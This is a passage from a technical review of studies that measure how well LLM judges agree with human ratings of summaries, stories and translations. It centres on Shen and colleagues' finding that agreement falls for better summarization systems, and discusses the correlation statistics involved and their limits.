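| Quality | Teachers' average, human stories | Teachers' average, GPT-2 stories | Tau, human stories | Tau, GPT-2 stories |
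|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 3.76 | 3.56 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Cohesiveness | 4.29 | 3.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Likability | 3.78 | 2.59 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.35 | 2.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The LLM's agreement with the teachers was about equally weak on both sets of stories, with an average tau of 0.22 for the human stories and 0.23 for the GPT-2 stories. However, the teachers agreed with one another less about the GPT-2 stories. For example, their Krippendorff's alpha for cohesiveness was 0.32 on the human stories and 0.14 on the GPT-2 stories. Noisier human ratings usually lower a judge's correlation with them, so the LLM may have been slightly better at ranking the GPT-2 stories than its tau suggests.

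Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, compared ChatGPT with automatic metrics on five datasets. On SummEval, they calculated the Spearman correlation with human ratings for each source article and averaged the results. ChatGPT reached 0.43 with the best of four prompts, compared with 0.39 for the best automatic metric, a version of BARTScore trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and 0.19 for ROUGE-1. When the summaries of all the articles were pooled, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.385 and that of the best version of BARTScore was 0.387.

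Results on the other datasets varied widely. On short stories, ChatGPT's per-source correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for the best automatic metric and almost zero for ROUGE. On Newsroom summaries, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.50 and BARTScore's was 0.65. On RealSumm, another set of news summaries, ChatGPT's was only 0.20 with one of its prompts, while ROUGE-1's was 0.50.

Wang and colleagues attributed the RealSumm result to how people had rated the summaries. The raters listed the facts in a reference summary and counted how many appeared in each system's summary. Like ROUGE, this method rewards similarity to the reference. The crowd workers in the study by Goyal and colleagues saw no references and often preferred summaries that differed from the references. Whether ROUGE or an LLM agrees better with people therefore depends partly on what the researchers asked people to do.

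Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, raised the SummEval figure by using GPT-4 and a more elaborate procedure. The LLM first turns the grading criteria into a list of steps, and then follows the steps to score each summary. Because LLMs often favor one number, such as 3, and rarely give decimals even when asked, Liu and colleagues replaced the single score with an average weighted by how likely the LLM is to give each one:

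$$\text{score}=\sum_{i} p(s_i)\,s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a possible score and $p(s_i)$ is its probability. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues had it rate each summary 20 times and used the frequency of each score as its probability. Twelve 3s and eight 4s would give a summary a score of 3.4.

GPT-4's average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.51. UniEval, a metric trained to evaluate text, reached 0.47, and the same procedure with GPT-3.5 reached 0.40. GPT-4 also reached 0.59 on chatbot replies and 0.61 on the factual consistency of summaries. Liu and colleagues call the SummEval correlations "summary-level", but their ROUGE figures are identical to the per-source ones that Wang and colleagues reported, so the correlations are per-source.

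Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4 score higher-quality news summaries, written by freelancers and by GPT-3.5. They grouped the summaries by whether human judges preferred the freelancer's, preferred GPT-3.5's or found the two equally good. In all three groups, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score, but only by a fraction of a point. GPT-4 may be biased toward text from similar models. But Liu and colleagues also suggest that output from good systems is naturally hard to evaluate, because the human judges barely agreed with one another about these summaries (their alpha was 0.07). We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

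### Twenty datasets at once

Each of these early studies used a handful of datasets. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 20 into JUDGE-BENCH, which has over 70,000 rated items. In the 2025 revision, the researchers tested 11 LLMs, giving them the original human raters' instructions where possible and telling them to answer without explaining. Asking for reasoning first, or adding examples, did not reliably help.

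Bavaresco and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation over each whole dataset for ratings on a scale, and Cohen's kappa for labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, 0.50, and an average kappa of 0.28, but scores varied widely across datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
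| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| WMT 2020 | English-to-German translations | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| NewsRoom | News summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Topical Chat | Chatbot replies | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column shows how well a single human rater matched the combined judgment of all the raters. GPT-4o exceeded this figure on recipes, although Bavaresco and colleagues call it an upper bound. This can happen because a single person's ratings are noisy. GPT-4o scored higher even though the human figure is inflated by counting each rater's own score in the combined judgment.

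How hard people found a task does not fully explain where the LLMs did badly. The human figures were similar on Topical Chat and NewsRoom, but GPT-4o's correlation was more than twice as high on NewsRoom. The best judge also varied by dataset. On SummEval, GPT-4o reached 0.35, while Mixtral-8x22B, a freely downloadable model, reached 0.54.

Translation results hint that LLM judges agree less with people about better text. JUDGE-BENCH includes outputs from the 2020 and 2023 rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition, and machine translation improved between those years. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.63 on English-to-German translations from 2020 and 0.22 on those from 2023. For Chinese to English, it was 0.54 and 0.17. The five other LLMs with detailed results also had lower correlations on the 2023 translations in both language pairs. But the human scores changed too.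 The 2020 scores combine the work of three professional translators, while Bavaresco and colleagues give no human comparison for 2023, which suggests that each translation had only one rating. Single ratings are noisier, which could explain part of the drop.

Two other patterns in JUDGE-BENCH are hard to interpret for similar reasons. On rating scales, all the LLMs agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, which LLMs pick up easily. All the LLMs also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text, but the tasks differed. For human-written text, raters mostly judged properties such as grammaticality or toxicity, while for machine-generated text they judged how well a system did its job.

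### Comparisons from 2026

Newer LLMs have not narrowed the range of agreement figures. The highest figures come from tasks with fairly definite answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators sorted answers about little-known facts into three categories. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters used the same rubric to score 100 answers to questions that require linking several facts.

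LLM judges agreed less with people on stories and interviews. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compares three LLM judges with people on 200 retold stories. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had five LLMs explain in one sentence what teachers and interviewers meant by their remarks in interviews. They then compared the LLM judge's average score for each LLM with the average human score.

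The lowest figures come from small judges grading weak text. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two LLMs that run on an ordinary computer graded 300 answers written by a very small version of GPT-2. The table also includes an older study of patent summaries, *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), because it used one of the same small judges.

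| Study | Judge | Human side | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalizable Model Editing* | An LLM with the raters' rubric | Scores for 100 answers | Pooled Pearson | 0.88 factuality, 0.86 fluency |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Labels by three annotators | Cohen's kappa, separately for four answering models | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Scores by master's students, 30 patents | System-level Spearman, five systems | 0.82 to 0.90 |
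| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | The same | The same | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Han, Shin and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three trained raters for each of 60 responses | System-level Spearman, five systems | 0.60 |
| *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | Gemini 3 Flash | Median of three raters | Pooled Spearman, average of four qualities | 0.44 |
| Tiwari | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of nine raters | Pooled Pearson | 0.34 |
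| Tiwari | Llama-3-8B | The same | The same | 0.28 |

Noisy human ratings cannot explain Tiwari's low figures, because the average correlation between pairs of the nine raters was 0.97, which is high for open-ended answers. The judges were too generous. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B scored the answers an average of 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B 10 points higher. The judges were also consistent. When Tiwari repeated the grading three times, Llama-3-8B gave the same score each time for 97 percent of the answers. Repeating a judgment therefore shows little about whether people would agree with it.

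*Blind Men and the Elephant* reports agreement separately for each answering model, which allows a rough check of whether quality affects agreement. According to the human annotators, Kimi K3 recalled the facts completely in 44 percent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 35 percent. The kappas, in the same order, were 0.87, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.88, so agreement did not steadily rise or fall with quality. However, a trend would be hard to see with only four models of fairly similar ability. The judge was slightly lenient with all four and most lenient with its own answers, for which its rate of complete recall was two percentage points higher than the annotators' rate.

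A study by He and colleagues reexamined three datasets, covering code summaries, commit messages and code readability. It found that newer LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better than those in the original studies, which included GPT-4 and Mistral Large. The original judges also agreed with people less well than another person would have.

To establish this with a fair human comparison, He and colleagues compared each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. Studies often compare the judge with the combined score of several raters but compare the raters only with one another, which gives the judge a less noisy target. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that its LLM judges matched the majority vote of human annotators better than the annotators matched one another,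 but similarly cautions that this comparison favors the judges.

Researchers can also be misled by looking only at texts on which raters disagreed. This selection guarantees that those raters will look inconsistent, and anyone whose ratings weren't used to make it will look better by comparison. On code summaries selected this way, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to judge content better than people did, but when He and colleagues put a human rater in its place, that person seemed to outperform the others too.

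### How 0.3 and 0.9 can both be right

Llama-3-8B appears near both ends of the table. Its system-level correlation with human ratings of the overall quality of patent summaries was 0.90, while its pooled correlation on GPT-2's answers was 0.28. The tasks differed, but the different levels of aggregation alone could explain most of the gap.

Suppose that every human score and every judge score is the true quality of the system that wrote the text, plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally large on both sides. If the pooled correlation is $r$ and each system wrote $n$ texts, then with many systems the system-level correlation is

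$$r_{\text{system}}=\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With a pooled correlation of 0.3 and 30 texts per system, the system-level correlation is 9/9.7, or 0.93. In this example the judge's scores don't separate any system's good texts from its bad ones, so its per-system correlation is 0.

Both system-level studies in the table also have only five systems. Without ties, swapping two neighbors in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.90. GPT-4 made this one error in the patent study, swapping the two worst systems on overall quality. A random ranking of five systems has a 1 in 24 chance of reaching 0.90 or better. Han, Shin and colleagues calculated 20 correlations between individual judge scores and human criteria, and two of them were 0.90, which is weak evidence of agreement. Their overall correlation of 0.60 had a p-value of 0.28, so chance could easily have produced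 it.

Han, Shin and colleagues still recommend LLM judges for eliminating the weakest systems, because the judge and the human raters put the same two LLMs in the bottom two places. The judge ranked GPT-5.1, the human raters' favorite, third. These results fit the idea that judges recognize poor systems more reliably than they rank good ones, but a random ranking would also get the bottom two right one time in ten. The judge barely distinguished between responses on coherence, giving 59 of the 60 a perfect score.

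Noise in the human ratings also limits pooled correlations. If raters' errors are independent, a judge's expected correlation with their average score can be no higher than the square root of that average's reliability. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, the correlation between one person's scores and the median of the other two was 0.40. This implies a reliability of roughly 0.33 for one rater and 0.59 for three together (treating medians as averages), so a perfect judge would reach about 0.77. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.44 against all three raters, which is well short of perfect but about what a fourth person would be expected to reach. Its lead over the human 0.40 is therefore about what would be expected from comparing it with three people instead of two. Tiwari's judges had a similar correlation of 0.34, but the human raters in that study agreed almost perfectly, so this was a much worse result.

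The studies also use different statistics. If the scores follow a bell curve and have no ties, Chiang and Lee's average tau of about 0.22 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.34, close to Tiwari's result for Qwen2.5-7B. Studies that ask judges to choose between two answers, as Zheng and colleagues did with MT-Bench, report the percentage of matching choices, which is on a different scale from a correlation.

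Agreement also depends on the mix of texts. In the patent study, people gave GPT-3.5's summaries an average of 4.45 out of 5 for overall quality, while no other system scored above 2.60. A judge that can tell only that GPT-3.5 is far better than the rest already gets part of the ranking right. Such gaps also raise pooled correlations, so Shen and colleagues, who reported pooled correlations, calculated a separate one for each system as well.

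## Shen et al.: agreement measured separately for each summarization system

Shen and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each system to test whether agreement with human ratings fell as the systems got better. Their two main judges were ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of March 1, 2023) and GPT-4 (the version of March 14, 2023). ChatGPT graded in three formats: reason-then-score, multiple-choice and head-to-head. GPT-4 used only reason-then-score, which had worked best for ChatGPT. In the reason-then-score and multiple-choice formats, the judges graded all 1,200 SummEval summaries separately on each of the four dimensions, at the least random setting and with no memory of earlier summaries. The human score for each summary was the average of three experts' ratings.

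The judges' pooled correlations with the expert ratings were high by the standards of 2023. For consistency, the Spearman correlation was 0.556 for GPT-4 and 0.423 for ChatGPT, compared with 0.413 for the best version of BARTScore and 0.155 for ROUGE-1. An automatic metric led only on coherence, where a version of BARTScore reached 0.461 and GPT-4 reached 0.427.

Within single systems, agreement was lower. The table gives Spearman correlations for the reason-then-score format.

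| Dimension | ChatGPT, pooled | ChatGPT, average per-system | GPT-4, pooled | GPT-4, average per-system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Consistency | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

ChatGPT's correlation with expert ratings of consistency is more than twice as high when all systems' summaries are pooled as it is on average within a single system. Much of its agreement with the experts came from scoring some systems lower than others, rather than from distinguishing a single system's faithful summaries from its unfaithful ones.

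### The meta-correlation

Shen and colleagues start with the quality of each system, $Q_i$, which is the average human score of its summaries:

$$Q_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{ij}$$

As before, $h_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ are the human and judge scores for system $i$'s summary of article $j$, and $n$ is the number of summaries per system, 100. The judge's performance on that system, $P_i$, is the per-system correlation:

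$$P_i=\text{Corr}_j(h_{ij},\,m_{ij})$$

The meta-correlation, $M$, is the correlation between quality and performance over the 12 systems:

$$M=\text{Corr}_i(Q_i,\,P_i)$$

If a judge agrees with people equally well whatever the quality of the system, $M$ should be close to zero. A negative $M$ means that agreement tends to be lower for better systems, but $M$ doesn't measure the size of the drop or the overall level of agreement. If a judge's correlation with people fell steadily from 0.90 on the worst system to 0.80 on the best, its Spearman $M$ would be −1, even though its agreement was high on every system. The per-system correlations are therefore at least as informative as $M$.

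### Consistency, system by system

The next table has the figures for consistency, with the best system at the top. The ranks run from highest to lowest.

| System | Quality ($Q$) | Quality rank | ChatGPT's correlation ($P$) | ChatGPT's rank | GPT-4's correlation ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-ext-abs | 4.96 | 1 | 0.087 | 9 | undefined |
| Closed book decoder | 4.95 | 2 | 0.189 | 5 | 0.158 |
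| BART | 4.94 | 3 | −0.072 | 11 | 0.346 |
| T5 | 4.93 | 4 | −0.086 | 12 | 0.390 |
| Pegasus | 4.91 | 5 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.360 |
| Multi-task | 4.90 | 6 | 0.114 | 8 | −0.040 |
| ROUGESal | 4.82 | 7 | 0.178 | 6 | 0.535 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 4.67 | 8 | 0.119 | 7 | 0.349 |
| Pointer Generator | 4.65 | 9 | 0.229 | 4 | 0.449 |
| Bottom-Up | 4.25 | 10 | 0.305 | 3 | 0.518 |
| GPT-2 | 3.40 | 11 | 0.528 | 1 | 0.378 |
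| Improve-abs | 3.27 | 12 | 0.404 | 2 | 0.529 |

For ChatGPT, the two rankings are close to opposites. The squared differences between them add up to 506, and Spearman's formula for rankings without ties gives

$$M = 1-\frac{6\times 506}{12\times(12^2-1)} = -0.77$$

Shen and colleagues report −0.811. The difference probably comes from the near-tie between BART and the closed book decoder, whose printed averages are 4.94 and 4.95. If those two systems swap places, the squared differences add up to 518 and $M$ is −0.811. The swap also reproduces the published consistency figures for ChatGPT's multiple-choice scores and for GPT-4. Rounding can't reverse the order of two averages, so Shen and colleagues probably used slightly different averages from the printed ones. The relationship is strongly negative in either order.

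ChatGPT's scores for GPT-2's summaries had a correlation of 0.528 with the experts' scores, so it was reasonably good at picking out the more faithful ones. For BART's summaries, the correlation was −0.072, no better than random scoring. But BART's average of 4.94 leaves little room for the experts' scores to vary, which can lower the correlation even for a good judge.

Weak systems, by contrast, make obvious errors. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho et al., 2026) reproduces a summary by Improve-abs, the lowest-rated system. In the source article, the Sky Sports pundit Paul Merson mocks the footballer Andros Townsend for coming on as a late substitute in a 0–0 draw. In the summary, Merson is the substitute and Townsend scores in the 89th minute. All three experts gave the summary 1 out of 5 for consistency.

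Faulty reasoning does not seem to explain why ChatGPT agrees less with the experts on good systems. Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave irrelevant reasons in 42 percent of its consistency evaluations for Improve-abs and only 10 percent for T5, yet its correlation with the experts was higher on Improve-abs (0.404) than on T5 (−0.086).

GPT-4 agreed with human ratings much better than ChatGPT did on the three systems with the highest overall ratings. Its consistency correlations for BART, T5 and Pegasus were between 0.35 and 0.39, while ChatGPT's were all around zero. On GPT-2, GPT-4 agreed with human ratings less well than ChatGPT did. GPT-4 gave every summary by Unified-ext-abs a 5, so its correlation for that system is undefined and its $M$ covers only 11 systems.

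### Other dimensions, judges and metrics

The table below gives Spearman meta-correlations. With 12 systems and no real relationship, chance would produce a value beyond about ±0.58 one time in 20.

| Judge or metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | −0.042 | −0.811 | −0.748 | −0.559 |
| ChatGPT, multiple-choice | −0.175 | −0.818 | −0.622 | −0.350 |
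| GPT-4, reason-then-score | −0.531 | −0.600 | −0.839 | −0.958 |
| BARTScore | −0.916 | −0.266 | 0.154 | −0.769 |
| BARTScore trained on news summaries | −0.748 | −0.671 | −0.510 | −0.825 |
| BERTScore | −0.413 | −0.580 | −0.455 | −0.685 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.000 | −0.490 | −0.420 | −0.420 |

ChatGPT's meta-correlation for coherence is close to zero. For example, its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.38 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for Pegasus, although the experts rated Pegasus half a point higher.

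The most extreme value for an LLM judge is GPT-4's −0.958 on relevance. Its per-system correlation was 0.510 for Bottom-Up, one of the weakest systems, and 0.005 for Pegasus, the best. Shen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to be truthful may have made it less sensitive to whether a summary is informative, though they leave this for others to test. GPT-4's scores suggest a simpler cause. Its average relevance scores for BART, Pegasus and T5 were 4.95 to 4.97, so nearly every summary got a 5, while the experts' averages for the same systems were 4.23 to 4.26. A judge can't rank summaries it scores the same, so the ceiling effect here is in GPT-4's scores as well as the human ones.

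GPT-4's meta-correlation on consistency also depends on the type of correlation used. It is −0.600 with Spearman's but only −0.103 with Pearson's. By Pearson's correlation, GPT-4 agreed with the experts most on T5's summaries, at 0.748, and its agreement on GPT-2's was among the lowest, at 0.362. Pearson's correlation gives extra weight to texts that score far below the rest, so GPT-4 may have caught T5's few serious errors while failing to order its other summaries. The Pearson figures are more relevant to someone who mainly wants to catch unfaithful summaries, and they show little or no loss of agreement on better systems.

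BARTScore also has strongly negative meta-correlations, so the pattern is not limited to prompted LLMs. Shen and colleagues think biases in neural models are a likely cause, because none of the ROUGE metrics, which are not neural, has a significantly negative meta-correlation. But ROUGE's pooled correlations with the experts are only 0.05 to 0.32, so its agreement has less room to fall on good systems.

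Shen and colleagues also tried three alternative prompts with ChatGPT, including the one Wang and colleagues used, and three sizes of Llama 2, a freely downloadable LLM. With the three main configurations, this makes nine judges and 36 Spearman meta-correlations, of which 34 are negative. The two positive values come from the smallest Llama 2, which barely agreed with people. On consistency, all nine judges have values between −0.52 and −0.82. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model. However, the 36 values are not independent, because every judge graded the same summaries and was compared with the same expert ratings.

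### Choosing the better system

Researchers often need to know only which of two systems is better. To test whether LLM judges can identify the better one, Shen and colleagues compared the 12 systems in pairs. For each article, the system with the higher-scoring summary got a point, and each system got half a point if the scores tied. The system with more points over the 100 articles won. A judge was correct if its scores led to the same winner as the experts' scores, or if both led to an exact tie.

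The systems form 66 possible pairs. As a harder test, Shen and colleagues also listed the 11 pairs of systems that are adjacent in the overall human ranking, such as BART and Pegasus. The table shows the number of correct choices, averaged over the four dimensions. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Judge or metric | All 66 pairs | 11 closest pairs | Other 55 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
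| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | 58.5 | 7.0 | 51.5 |
| ChatGPT, multiple-choice | 57.0 | 6.75 | 50.25 |
| ChatGPT, head-to-head | not tested | 6.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4, reason-then-score | 56.0 | 6.75 | 49.25 |
| BARTScore, best version | 51.5 | 7.0 | 44.5 |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.75 | 3.75 | 41.0 |

ChatGPT chose correctly in 89 percent of all pairs but in only 64 percent of the closest ones (7 of 11). Its accuracy on the other 55 pairs was 94 percent. Exact ties are rare, so a coin toss would get about half of the 11 closest pairs right, and ChatGPT's result is not far above that. Shen and colleagues put random performance lower, at one third, because they assume that a tie is as likely as a win for either system. GPT-4 did no better than ChatGPT, and neither did ChatGPT when asked to compare the two summaries directly.

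Some of these errors involve systems that the experts scored equally or almost equally. On relevance, the experts' scores gave Pegasus 50.5 points and BART 49.5, so a judge that preferred BART was counted as wrong over a one-point difference. On fluency, the experts' scores tied Unified-ext-abs and ROUGESal, and ChatGPT was counted as wrong because it preferred one of them.

Other errors are large. The 11 pairs are close in their average over all four dimensions, but not necessarily in each one. GPT-2 and Bottom-Up rank next to each other overall, but the experts' average coherence ratings were 3.63 for GPT-2 and 2.73 for Bottom-Up. GPT-2 won that comparison by 76 points to 24, but ChatGPT preferred Bottom-Up when it compared the summaries head-to-head.

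The judges generally underrated GPT-2's coherence. By average score, the experts ranked it fourth of the 12 systems, while ChatGPT ranked it tenth with reason-then-score and GPT-4 ranked it eleventh. GPT-2's summaries were readable but often unfaithful, and the judges may have deducted coherence points for factual errors. In explaining one coherence score, GPT-4 marked the summary down partly for naming the wrong target of Merson's feud.

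The test therefore combines two problems. Judges struggle when the human preference is slight, and they sometimes confuse one dimension of quality with another. Only the first problem relates to the size of the quality gap.

### A warning sign without human ratings

The per-system correlations require human ratings, which a team evaluating a new system usually doesn't have. As a substitute, Shen and colleagues suggest having the same LLM score a system's summaries in two formats and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores:

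$$R_i=\text{Corr}_j\left(m^{\text{reason}}_{ij},\,m^{\text{choice}}_{ij}\right)$$

The team relies on the LLM's scores if $R_i$ is above a chosen threshold and hires human raters if it is below.

Shen and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT agreed better with the experts on systems with a higher $R_i$. The table gives the Spearman correlation between $R_i$ and how well ChatGPT's scores correlated with human scores for each system.

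| Dimension | Reason-then-score | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| Consistency | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.322 |
| Relevance | 0.168 | 0.091 |

$R_i$ worked as a warning sign for both formats on consistency and for one format each on coherence and fluency. It worked for neither on relevance, because it was between 0.45 and 0.59 for every system. For the closed book decoder, $R_i$ on relevance was 0.584, one of the highest values, but ChatGPT's reason-then-score correlation with the experts was only 0.252. For Pointer Generator, $R_i$ was lower, at 0.517, but the correlation was about twice as high, at 0.519.

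Even on consistency, a high $R_i$ is only modestly reassuring. ChatGPT's reason-then-score correlation with the experts averages 0.29 across the five systems that pass a threshold of 0.4, and 0.08 across the seven that fail. The threshold correctly flags BART, T5 and Pegasus, but it passes Unified-ext-abs, for which the correlation is 0.087. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold is hard to choose and may vary between datasets.

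A basic weakness of the method is that one LLM can make the same mistake in both formats. Repeating the same prompt is even more prone to this problem, as Tiwari's study showed with judges that were consistent but too generous.

Inconsistency is more useful as a sign that something is wrong. In *Rating Roulette*, Llama 3.1 was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 at detecting unfaithful summaries, and its accuracy varied more from run to run. *Who can we trust?* (2026) looks for contradictions in LLM judges' comparisons of SummEval summaries, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Judges with more contradictions also had lower reliability as estimated by a statistical model, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two measures. However, this estimate does not directly measure agreement with people, and it compares judges with one another, so it does not identify the summarization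 systems on which a given judge is likely to fail.

### How much 12 systems can show

Each per-system correlation comes from 100 summaries, so a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. Most neighboring systems in the consistency table are therefore too close to tell apart. The extremes are far enough apart to distinguish. With ChatGPT as the judge, the interval is about 0.37 to 0.66 for GPT-2's summaries and −0.26 to 0.13 for BART's. These intervals are approximate because the usual formula assumes scores follow a bell curve, and BART's are nearly all at the top of the scale.

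Sampling error also makes the 12 correlations vary. If ChatGPT agreed with the experts equally well on every system, its consistency correlations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The actual standard deviation is 0.18, so at least some of the differences between systems are real. For coherence, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the actual one is just under 0.10, so there is little sign that ChatGPT's agreement varied between systems. This fits its near-zero meta-correlation on coherence.

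The meta-correlation has only 12 data points. The 95 percent interval for −0.811 runs from about −0.95 to −0.44, which excludes zero but leaves the strength of the relationship very uncertain. For ChatGPT's −0.042 on coherence, the interval is about −0.60 to 0.55. GPT-4's value for coherence, −0.531, lies inside that interval, so these data don't show that GPT-4 is less stable than ChatGPT on coherence.

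The consistency result also depends a good deal on the weakest systems. Without GPT-2, Improve-abs and Bottom-Up, ChatGPT's meta-correlation weakens from −0.81 to −0.57, which could be chance with only nine systems. Part of the reason is that the remaining nine differ little in quality, with average consistency scores between 4.65 and 4.96. Leaving out BART, T5 and Pegasus instead gives −0.87, so those three newer systems alone don't explain the pattern. It is mostly a contrast between a few clearly unfaithful systems and many nearly faultless ones, with little evidence about systems in between.

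Random error in the per-system correlations usually pulls a meta-correlation toward zero, so it is unlikely to explain such strong negative values. A larger concern is that the 12 systems are not a random sample, just those researchers happened to have built by 2019. They also all summarized the same 100 articles, and the same three experts rated the summaries. Shen and colleagues warn that their choice of systems could have biased the result and that more summaries per system might raise the correlations.

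### Newer judges and newer summaries

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have calculated the meta-correlation with judges from 2025 or 2026, or with summaries from newer systems. Shen and colleagues' experiment cannot be repeated exactly because OpenAI has withdrawn the version of ChatGPT they used, but they published all of its outputs. Several later studies test parts of the finding.

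*References Matter* (2025) compares SummEval with GUMSum, a dataset that includes summaries by LLMs. Correlations between automatic metrics and human ratings of individual summaries were generally lower on GUMSum. The paper presents this as further evidence that agreement falls as quality rises. However, the comparison did not include LLM judges, and the two datasets differ in more than the quality of their summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tests LLM judges on newer summaries and finds that their agreement with people varies considerably by domain, language and dimension. GPT-4o was the most stable judge across domains and languages, but the study did not check stability across levels of quality.

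*The Progress Illusion* (2025) likewise reports that all the LLM judges it covers correlated poorly with human judgments when the systems they ranked were similar in ability. Judges that compared every system with one fixed reference system ranked well only within a certain range of ability, even when their overall correlation was high. So a judge's usefulness at a given quality level may depend on what it compares the text with.

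A study of grammar correction comes closest to testing whether agreement falls for the best systems. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) ranks correction systems by human judgment and calculates GPT-4's system-level correlation for four neighboring systems at a time, starting with the top four. GPT-4's correlations stayed fairly high and stable, while older metrics often had no correlation or a negative one. GPT-4's correlation dropped sharply in one of the two sets of human rankings, but for the systems ranked seventh to tenth, not the best ones. Better output did not mean worse agreement in this study, although four systems are very few for a correlation, and ranking systems is easier than ranking one system's texts.

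For newer judges on SummEval, the only available figures combine all systems. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the small LLM Phi-4 had Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.62 for coherence, 0.56 for consistency, 0.48 for relevance and 0.42 for fluency. Most of the other small judges it lists also had their lowest correlation on fluency.

Haldar and colleagues had two medium-sized LLMs, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the summaries of all 16 SummEval systems. They compared the judges' scores with the experts' median, using Krippendorff's alpha on scores rounded to whole numbers and Kendall's tau-b on unrounded ones. For comparison, they calculated alpha between each expert and the median of the other two.

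| Dimension | One expert, alpha | Gemma 3, alpha | Qwen 3.5, alpha | Gemma 3, tau-b | Qwen 3.5, tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

On three dimensions, the judges' agreement with the experts is fairly close to a single expert's or higher. On fluency their alpha is negative, which is worse than random scoring. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' score in only 13 percent of cases and Qwen 3.5 in 25 percent, mostly because they scored too low. Their tau-b is positive, so they still tended to rank more fluent summaries higher. One likely reason for the low scores is that the instructions told the judges to look for capitalization errors,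 and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

This failure on good text differs from the one the meta-correlation $M$ measures. Lowering all of a system's scores by the same amount doesn't change the per-system correlation, so a judge could be far too harsh on fluent summaries without affecting $M$.

Haldar and colleagues also searched the two judges' internal activity for patterns that were more common with summaries the experts had rated well, or with ones they had rated badly. In Gemma 3, they found 66 patterns associated with inconsistent summaries and 21 with consistent ones. Patterns for bad summaries outnumbered those for good ones in seven of eight combinations of judge and dimension. This would fit the idea that LLM judges are better at recognizing flaws than degrees of merit.

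But bad summaries are rare in SummEval on most dimensions, and Haldar and colleagues point out that this makes it easier for patterns associated with bad summaries to pass the statistical test. On coherence, where good and bad summaries are about equally common, Gemma 3 had only slightly more patterns for bad summaries, and Qwen 3.5 had more for good ones (36 compared with 21). On relevance, both judges had more patterns for bad summaries than the imbalance would account for.

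## Whether high quality or a narrow spread of quality lowers the correlation

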